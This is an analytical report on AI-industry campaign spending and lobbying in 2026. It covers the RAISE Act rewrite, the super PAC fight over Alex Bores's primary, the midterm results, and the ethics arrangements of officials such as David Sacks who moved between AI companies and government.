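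The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms and spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the Act appeared more than six million times for less than $60,000. Some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Universities also took part in the advertising against the bill, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

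Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendment, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. He took part in the negotiations, so his account is good evidence that investors applied pressure. It is weaker evidence that this pressure caused the changes, because a sponsor who gave up much of his bill has a reason to blame powerful opponents.

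Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul asked for more changes to the bill than some of the industry wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, New York's main technology trade group, had preferred some of the bill's language to California's. Hochul may have listened more to the venture capitalists, or she may have wanted the same rules as California. President Trump was also about to sign his order against state AI laws, and a law that matched California's would have been a less conspicuous target.

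Both sides raised money for Hochul. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a dinner that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Some of The American Prospect's sources suggested that she had left the bill unsigned for months to collect as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions". Since both sides raised money for her, it is hard to argue that donations alone explain the rewrite. Public opinion does not explain it either, since a poll found that 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported the bill and more than 150 parents had asked her to sign it unchanged.

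Leading the Future ran its first advertisement against Bores the same week the rewrite became public. One person who had seen the governor's changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That person opposed the changes and was guessing. Hochul's staff had probably begun drafting before the advertisement ran, but the super PAC's plan to attack Bores had been public since November. If the campaign against Bores did influence her, it helped remove a halt power from a bill that had already passed.

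### The advertisements and the money

Bores was running in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The first advertisement said the RAISE Act was "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", the same argument the industry had used for preemption in Congress. The primary was six months away, and Lapowsky suggested Hochul might have been part of the intended audience. Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

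Bores's opponents could also attack him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities. He said he quit during Trump's first term over the company's work for those authorities. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported that this history added to the tension in the race. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, co-founded Palantir.

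Leading the Future paid for the attacks through Think Big, its arm for Democratic races. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put the total at $1.22 million in mid-February, and by 9 June Think Big had reported $6.46 million. The money went to digital, cable and streaming advertisements and direct mail. Bores said in Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* that he was the target of a $100 million campaign. Leading the Future had roughly that much to spend on races across the country, and it eventually spent about a twelfth of that amount against him.

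Three super PACs supported Bores. The largest was Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First, a network that favours stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, created another, You Can Push Back. The third, Dream NYC, got $290,000 of its first $402,510 from an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). By early June the tracker had also recorded direct donations to Bores of $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, although OpenAI's president was a major donor to the super PAC attacking Bores.

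The table gives spending in millions of dollars. The 4 June figures come from Transformer, and the 9 June figures come from the super PACs' own reports, including Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The last column contains estimates, explained below.

| Super PAC | Position on Bores | By 4 June | By 9 June | Whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | 4.17 | 6.46 | 8.1 |
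| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | 3.01 | 3.90 | about 13.2 |
| You Can Push Back | For | 1.90 | – | about 4 to 4.6 |
| Dream NYC | For | 0.58 | – | about 1.2 to 1.8 |

Published spending totals for the race differ mainly because they count different groups. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) counted $21.3 million from the Leading the Future and Public First networks. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) reported more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First, a total of about $23.1 million. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, Public First would account for $13.2 million of Sledge's total, about $1.8 million less than Stan's figure.

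The most likely explanation is that Stan's figure for Public First includes Dream NYC, which was separate from the network but easy to count with it because its early money came largely from an Anthropic employee. Dream NYC (2026) reported raising $1.15 million between January and 3 June, which would account for most of the gap, and later gifts or rounding could account for the rest. You Can Push Back is a less likely explanation. It had already spent $1.9 million by 4 June, and Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million by mid-June, so including it would probably have taken the total well above $15 million.

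*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a third total that fits this explanation, with $19 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him. It seems to include every AI super PAC in the race. With Public First at $13.2 million, the other two groups would have spent about $5.8 million between them. On these estimates, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but about $9 million of Public First's spending came after 9 June, in the last two weeks before the vote.

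### Why Bores lost

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the primary on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second, ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

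Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, disagreed with the simplest reading, that the money punished a legislator for writing a safety law. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC got involved and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

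Calvin is probably right that the attack made Bores better known. It drew national news coverage, and much of the $19 million spent for him would probably have gone elsewhere if Leading the Future had not attacked him. But state legislators often poll in single digits at the start of a crowded race, and any well-funded campaign would have produced some of his rise. The narrow margin also weakens Calvin's argument. If a few thousand votes separated the candidates, $8 million of hostile advertising could have changed the result, even if the fight as a whole left Bores far stronger than he was at the start.

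A third explanation is that local factors favoured Lasher. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win and was backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, who contributed $10 million. That was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Hochul joined Lasher at his election-night party. According to City & State (2026), Bores had a weaker local donor base, with only 16 per cent of his donations coming from Manhattan. It linked this to his technology background and West Coast contacts. AI may also have mattered less to voters than to the donors. In a national survey by Blue Rose Research, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

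Lasher's advantages are the best explanation for his victory, because he had them regardless of what the AI groups did. The attack may have lost Bores votes on balance, but this is much less certain because it also brought him money and attention. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, because both leading candidates supported it.

### The effect on other legislators

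Legislators elsewhere may care less about why Bores lost than about what happened to him after he wrote the bill. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, which opposed the Act, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". In his account, Leading the Future wanted to show them that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted to show that it would support anyone who did.

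Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and no AI group spent heavily against him, which suggests that the threat applies mainly to legislators who lead on such bills. A legislator could conclude that voting for a safety bill is fairly safe but writing one may bring months of hostile advertising. That would make it harder to find a sponsor willing to defend halt powers through a long negotiation. But the same legislator would also have seen $19 million come in to defend Bores, which makes writing such a bill less politically risky.

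Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress. There is no public evidence that any legislator dropped, weakened or voted against an AI bill because of what happened to him. The strongest suspicion concerns Hochul, and it is based on timing and one anonymous guess. Deterrence would be hard to detect because legislators rarely announce that they have decided not to write a bill.

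In the few known cases, however, politicians did not back away from AI regulation. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs during his own campaign. He won his state Senate election on the same day that Bores lost and said he would keep working on AI. Gounardes also said he would try again to strengthen New York's law. These politicians had already committed themselves publicly, so their cases are weak evidence of how colleagues who were still deciding whether to take up the subject would react.

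Sledge found that AI super PACs sharply cut their spending on congressional races after the primaries, and suggested that the fight over Bores had forced them to "step away from the limelight".

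## AI super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Alex Bores's race was the most expensive in a national campaign. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some donors wanted light rules and one national AI law, while others wanted stricter rules. Most of the candidates these groups backed in close November races lost.

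### The crypto industry's example

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown in 2024 how one industry could use a super PAC to frighten legislators. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, built a very large reserve, spent some of it against a few candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties, as Sledge describes. The best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. The industry spent $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, and $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, according to Massoglia (2025) in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Money in Politics Roundup*.

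Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". By October 2025 Fairshake had $141 million, enough for only three or four more campaigns as large as the one in Ohio, but any member of Congress could imagine being the next target.

Brown's defeat was weaker evidence of the crypto industry's influence than the industry claimed. Donald Trump carried Ohio comfortably on the same day, so Brown might have lost without any crypto spending. In 2026 he ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, and crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reported that he won. His loss after $40 million in crypto spending and his win after $64 million suggest that the national mood mattered more than the money in both races.

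Some of the donors behind crypto super PACs have also funded one for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $70 million to Fairshake and other crypto super PACs before the 2024 election. In August 2025, their firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of the super PAC Leading the Future, which promised to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties (Fortune (2025)).

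### Two national networks and Meta's committees

Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, each have one super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican races, and a nonprofit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025 | A few months later |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, about $50 million | Anthropic, $20 million to the nonprofit in February 2026; Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, $1 million to a super PAC |
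| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main aim | One national AI law that overrides state laws | State power to regulate AI, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure by developers of advanced models |

Both networks support some safety rules, including protection for children online, and they differ most over whether federal law should override state law, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. None of the aims in the table would directly give officials the power to stop a model, but Public First's position would leave states free to create that power, as California and New York nearly did.

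Both networks backed some candidates who did not share their main aims. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a Republican running for the House in Texas. She told the Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override state AI laws, which Public First says it wants to protect.

Meta concentrated on state politics. It pledged tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere, according to Massoglia. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Meta has data centres in Texas, and the legislature is due to consider data-centre rules in 2027, so this spending may have had little to do with frontier models. But state races matter for halt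 orders, because the bills that came closest to creating an explicit halt power were state bills, and $1 million has much more effect in a legislative primary than in a Senate race.

Leading the Future also entered state politics. In early 2026 it sent $3 million to a Florida committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor (KERA News, 2026).

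Several smaller groups were also active. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from tech workers, to push for stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans and ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned against left-wing politicians regulating it. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit supported by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on how far they backed Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

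### The conditions on Anthropic's gift

Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action on the condition that the nonprofit use it to educate the public about AI policy and not to influence elections. The condition probably had little effect on how much Public First could spend on campaigns. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift would have freed the same amount of other donors' money for elections.

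Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead Public First Action, said in the spring of 2026 that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in hand. Anthropic was its only publicly known donor, so at least $30 million must have come from others. In the second quarter, which included the last months of the Bores race, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Anthropic's donation may have made that transfer easier even if Anthropic kept strictly to its condition.

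The condition also did not apply to Anthropic's staff. Amodei's $1 million went to Public First PAC, which can spend on elections, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that super PAC more than $2 million. Its filings list those gifts but not the donors behind the much larger transfer from the nonprofit, so the group, which campaigns for more openness from AI companies, relied heavily on anonymous money. In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

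### Payments through Delaware companies

Leading the Future disclosed its large donors but disclosed little about which firms it paid. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works for stricter campaign finance rules, filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to hide the real recipients of their spending (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

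Think Big reported paying more than $6.4 million, 96.8 per cent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission reported paying more than $4.1 million, 94.4 per cent of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying advertisements on a large scale. By late October, Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

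The complaint is plausible, since a company a few weeks old is unlikely to produce television advertisements, direct mail and digital campaigns by itself. Federal law requires a super PAC that pays firms through a shell company to name those firms. But the arrangement did not hide the donors, and the candidates the advertisements supported or attacked still had to be named in separate reports. Campaign Legal Center suggested that the advertising firms may have wanted to avoid scrutiny for working against AI regulation, or the anger of clients who expect them to serve only one party.

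Any penalty would come too late to affect the election. In October 2025 the FEC had only two of its six commissioners, too few to make enforcement decisions.

### Gifts to the president's allies

AI executives also gave money to committees close to Trump. These gifts may matter more for halt orders than the spending on Congress, because the officials who can act fastest against an AI company work for the president.

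Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave the same amount, and Microsoft gave $750,000. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company that Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. The Brockmans gave their $25 million to the same super PAC in September 2025.

MAGA Inc. raised $305 million in a little over a year after the 2024 election, although the Constitution bars Trump from running again. By February 2026 it had spent only $1.7 million on an election, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Donors would have had little reason to choose it if they wanted to win a particular race, and more reason if they wanted the president's goodwill, although some may simply have supported him.

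Campaign Legal Center argued that the industry's early gifts had brought "clear 'returns'" in policy. The timing only partly supports this. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, eight months before the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc., so their gift cannot have caused that decision. His December 2025 order against state AI laws came three months after the gift, but he had already supported overriding those laws. The gifts could still have made it politically riskier to order a halt at the donors' companies. An official who wanted to take an OpenAI model offline would have known that the company's president was one of the largest donors to the president's super PAC.

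Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, gave far more than any other AI executive. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that he spent about $445 million on the midterms. That is more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Counts of AI money usually leave out his spending because his committees supported Republicans generally and he has many interests besides AI, but an official deciding whether to act against xAI would have less reason to ignore it.

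### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from about $50 million to $250 million. Most of them measure different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First on congressional primaries | Sledge |
| Over $75 million | Money that the Leading the Future super PAC had raised by June 2026 | KERA News |
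| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats in the whole election cycle | Tech Influence Watch, quoted by Stan |
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future said its whole network had raised by the spring of 2026 | Axios |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from the AI industry to super PACs and nonprofits by September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and crypto groups together | White |

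The best figure for AI groups' spending on congressional races is $79 million, from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White runs. This is consistent with her total of $250 million for AI and crypto, of which she attributes $170 million to crypto. The $79 million excludes state races, most of the nonprofits' work, and money the groups raised but did not spend.

The amount Leading the Future said it had raised in the second half of 2025 was roughly $74 million more than its super PACs reported. Andreessen and Horowitz had together pledged $50 million, the Brockmans had pledged another $50 million, and each pair had paid half by the end of the year. If the network counted pledges as money raised, the unpaid $50 million would account for about two thirds of the gap.

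Money in the network's nonprofits probably accounts for most of the rest. NOTUS reported that the network claimed $70 million in cash at the end of 2025, but that its super PACs held only about $50 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) confirms the super PAC figure. The other $20 million was presumably in nonprofit accounts. The main donors later gave what they had promised. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Revolving Door Project puts Brockman's gifts at $50 million or more, which probably includes his wife's.

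Transfers within a network of super PACs can also inflate its fundraising total. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission between its launch and June 2026. Adding up the income of all three would count that $40 million twice.

### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The AI groups had largely stayed out of the races that decided control. Sledge compared their filings with independent race ratings and found that, by late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two main networks had spent at least $58 million by then, so that share was probably about $3 million.

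Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting cited by Stan. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who defeated her, called her "Data Center Darline." Stan put the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put it at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Late filings may explain the difference. Republicans had held both of the state's Senate seats since 2005, so Leading the Future may have considered Graham a fairly safe candidate.

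The table lists the competitive races with AI money that White considered settled the morning after the election. Four others were still too close to call. Some of the money was for primaries, as noted.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
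| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |
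| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

In these nine races, AI groups spent about $7.6 million on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side. Public First, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, which wanted stricter rules, spent about $2.5 million on the winning side and less than $1 million on the losing side. Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future backed no winners.

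White found that crypto and AI money lost nine of twelve competitive races, but this is weaker evidence about AI money alone. Of the $74.7 million that the two industries spent on the losing side, crypto groups spent $64 million in Ohio.

### What each side could claim

Party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Eight of the nine Republicans lost, including Marques, whom Public First had supported, and most of the stricter side's successful spending favoured Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its rival did lose the general-election race on which it had spent the most. But Public First had lost its own most expensive race in June, after spending more on Bores than all the AI groups together spent on the nine races in the table.

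The advertisements are even weaker evidence of what voters thought of AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two main networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw that advertisement and chose Gober were not endorsing a national AI law.

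Some candidates campaigned on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, called it the most important issue of the election and proposed banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. Rutinel, who also won, had sponsored Colorado's AI law. Both took strong positions on AI and won close races, though they might have won on other issues.

Leading the Future can make a better case from the primaries. It said it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and open primaries in safe districts are a good place to do that, because whoever wins the nomination will almost certainly win the seat. Money can matter in these primaries, where voters may know little about the candidates. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober in his primary. It also supported Jessica Steinmann and Jace Yarbrough, who won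 Republican nominations for other Texas seats.

Even so, the money may not have changed policy much. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that the groups were choosing candidates who already agreed with them. If Gober had lost, another conservative Republican with similar views on AI might well have won the seat. Leading the Future's Texas candidates were all Republicans, and Republicans will be in the minority in both chambers from January 2027.

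A super PAC can have a high win rate without having much influence. If a group gives $50,000 to each of 90 candidates who have a 95 per cent chance of winning, about 85 of them will win, and the group can advertise a success rate of about 95 per cent even if it changed no results. Fairshake's record in 2026 is similar. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

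Spending on candidates who are certain to win can still reward members of Congress who have been helpful, and may make it easier to get a meeting with a committee chair. But it does not show a legislator that she will lose the election if she opposes the industry.

### Does unspent money still deter?

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Its donors could also refill the account quickly, since Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about $100 million in little more than a year.

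Experts disagree about how this money influences policy. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told the Texas Tribune that officials would probably listen to an industry that had spent heavily and was likely to do so again, and "may be afraid of making them angry". If he is right, even unspent money could discourage legislators from creating or using a halt power. Roberts thinks the strategy is "to elect kindred spirits", in which case the money matters only if it helps determine who holds office when that decision is made.

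White's view is closer to Vandewalker's. Before the New York primary, she told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates". Such a threat depends on legislators believing that the money can defeat them. Brown's return to the Senate weakened that belief about crypto money, and AI groups have no victory in a close general election comparable to the one Fairshake claimed in 2024. The threat also depends on a few rich donors being willing to give again. One of them is the president of Altman's company, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

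The source of the money had also become a liability. In the spring of 2026, advocacy groups asked Democrats to refuse help from Leading the Future. In North Carolina, opponents ran an advertisement attacking Buckhout for having been backed by an AI super PAC, according to Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026). Candidates have less reason to fear a hostile AI super PAC if they can raise money and win votes by pointing to its opposition.

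Public anger was mostly about data centres. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed having one built in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that this anger had helped Democrats in important races.

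Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology rules, found messages about "tech accountability" in advertisements for 136 federal and governors' races. Democrats used them more than four times as often as Republicans. The count is a rough guide to concern about AI, because the group's search terms, such as "big tech", "surveillance" and "data center", also picked up advertisements about privacy and electricity bills. It may also have missed some advertisements on streaming television, which the group could not monitor. Still, campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the many that used this one probably didn't think it lost votes.

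Hostility to data centres makes it safer for politicians to oppose AI companies, but voters might not support blocking a model. Someone who objects to a data centre's noise and its effect on electricity bills may use a chatbot every day and be angry if the government switches it off. An attorney general may also find it harder to justify blocking a model than a data centre, because residents can see the harm a data centre does, while the evidence that a model is dangerous may be secret test results.

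The threat is probably now much weaker in general elections than in primaries. A national swing towards Democrats does not help a candidate in a Democratic primary, and turnout in primaries is low enough for a few million dollars of advertising to matter. Legislators in safe seats, whose only serious contest is the primary, therefore still have reason to worry about leading on a bill to create halt powers. However, they can also now expect Public First or its allies to spend money supporting them, as they did for Bores.

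The Democratic victory makes such a bill more likely to get a hearing, but Trump can veto it until January 2029, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Until then, officials he appoints will still control the quickest federal routes to a halt. Those officials do not run in primaries, so super PACs cannot threaten them directly, but they do have to consider what the president wants and perhaps where they will work after leaving government.

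## People who moved between AI companies and government

Few of the officials who can sign a halt order have worked for an AI company. Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau sends "is-informed" letters telling companies that certain exports need a license, is a trade lawyer. Pete Hegseth, who as defense secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems, was a television presenter. People from the industry who worked in government have more often advised the president or tested models. Former officials have also joined companies that want to know how the government makes decisions.

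### David Sacks, adviser and investor

David Sacks advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He could not stop a company himself, but he probably influenced federal AI policy more than anyone else from the industry. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017, and in 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), he agreed to join the administration only if he could keep working at Craft. The White House allowed this by making him an unpaid special government employee.

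Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, would have kept Sacks out of many decisions affecting companies he had invested in. In March 2025 the White House lifted that restriction with two waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. In a letter describing the crypto waiver, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). His remaining stakes in digital-asset companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, which the White House judged too little to affect his work. Axios (2025) reported that he was also selling his stakes in large AI companies such as Meta and xAI, according to a memo the White House posted online in June 2025.

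The Times found that Sacks, directly or through Craft, still had 449 investments with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The Times included those because they advertise AI products or services, and 41 of the companies have "AI" in their names. The White House said Sacks had sold or begun to sell over 99 per cent of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. Both figures could be right, because the Times counted companies that the White House did not consider potential conflicts. The public filings don't give the value of what he kept or the dates of his sales, so outsiders can't work out how much he stood to gain.

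Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR report and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had concluded he had no conflicts. The second claim seems to overstate the office's role. According to the crypto waiver, the White House consulted the office but made the decision itself.

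A halt order would have affected Sacks's investments mainly through start-ups that build products on other companies' models. If the government took one of those models offline, some of these start-ups would immediately lose their product, and a long halt might lower the value of the rest. He therefore had a financial reason to oppose halts in general, even after selling his stakes in several of the largest AI companies. But he might have opposed them anyway, since he wanted fast AI development with few rules. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and one of Sacks's harshest critics, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest.

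In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit. They calculated in their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2025) that he would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. An even split would come to about 130 working days a year in Washington. Since any day with more than trivial government work counts towards the limit, the arrangement could have been lawful only if he did almost none on his days in California.

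Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended, Bose reported for Reuters. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and two months later he helped delay Trump's executive order on the voluntary review of frontier models before release. The White House had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. Sacks had called Trump that day to object, Fortune (2026) reported.

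Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also lobbied against the order. Semafor reported that they succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office shared their views. OpenAI supported the order. One source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Sacks's call may therefore have given Trump a reason to do what he already wanted. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that shortened the review to 30 days, leaving officials less time to find evidence for a halt under another law.

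The one-year cooling-off period probably did not forbid the call, since Sacks was still one of Trump's official advisers. In September he was still commenting publicly on Anthropic. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he suggested that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had renewed interest in AI reform, was "orchestrated".

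### Officials with ordinary ethics terms

Michael Kratsios worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining the first Trump administration in 2017, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). His financial disclosure, published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics (2026), lists him as a managing director of Scale AI from March 2021 to January 2025. Scale prepares training data for AI developers. He then became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a full-time post that requires Senate confirmation. Government ethics officials reviewed his disclosure in 2026 and certified that he was complying with the rules.

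Ethan Klein, who also left Scale for a confirmed post, signed an agreement with the usual terms. He had resigned from Scale, promised to attend an ethics briefing within 15 days of his appointment, and could not change the agreement without approval from the U.S. Office of Government Ethics. For Kratsios, the one-year bar on cases involving a former employer would have ended by January 2026. A halt at a leading developer could hurt Scale, which sells to several such developers and is now 49 per cent owned by Meta, but it would affect Kratsios's finances only if he still held an interest in Scale.

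His office also relies on many people outside its full-time staff. The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) counted 21 full-time employees but 128 people who had to file confidential financial disclosures. Most of the others are probably part-time advisers or staff on loan. Their disclosures go to ethics officials, not the public, so outsiders cannot check them for AI investments.

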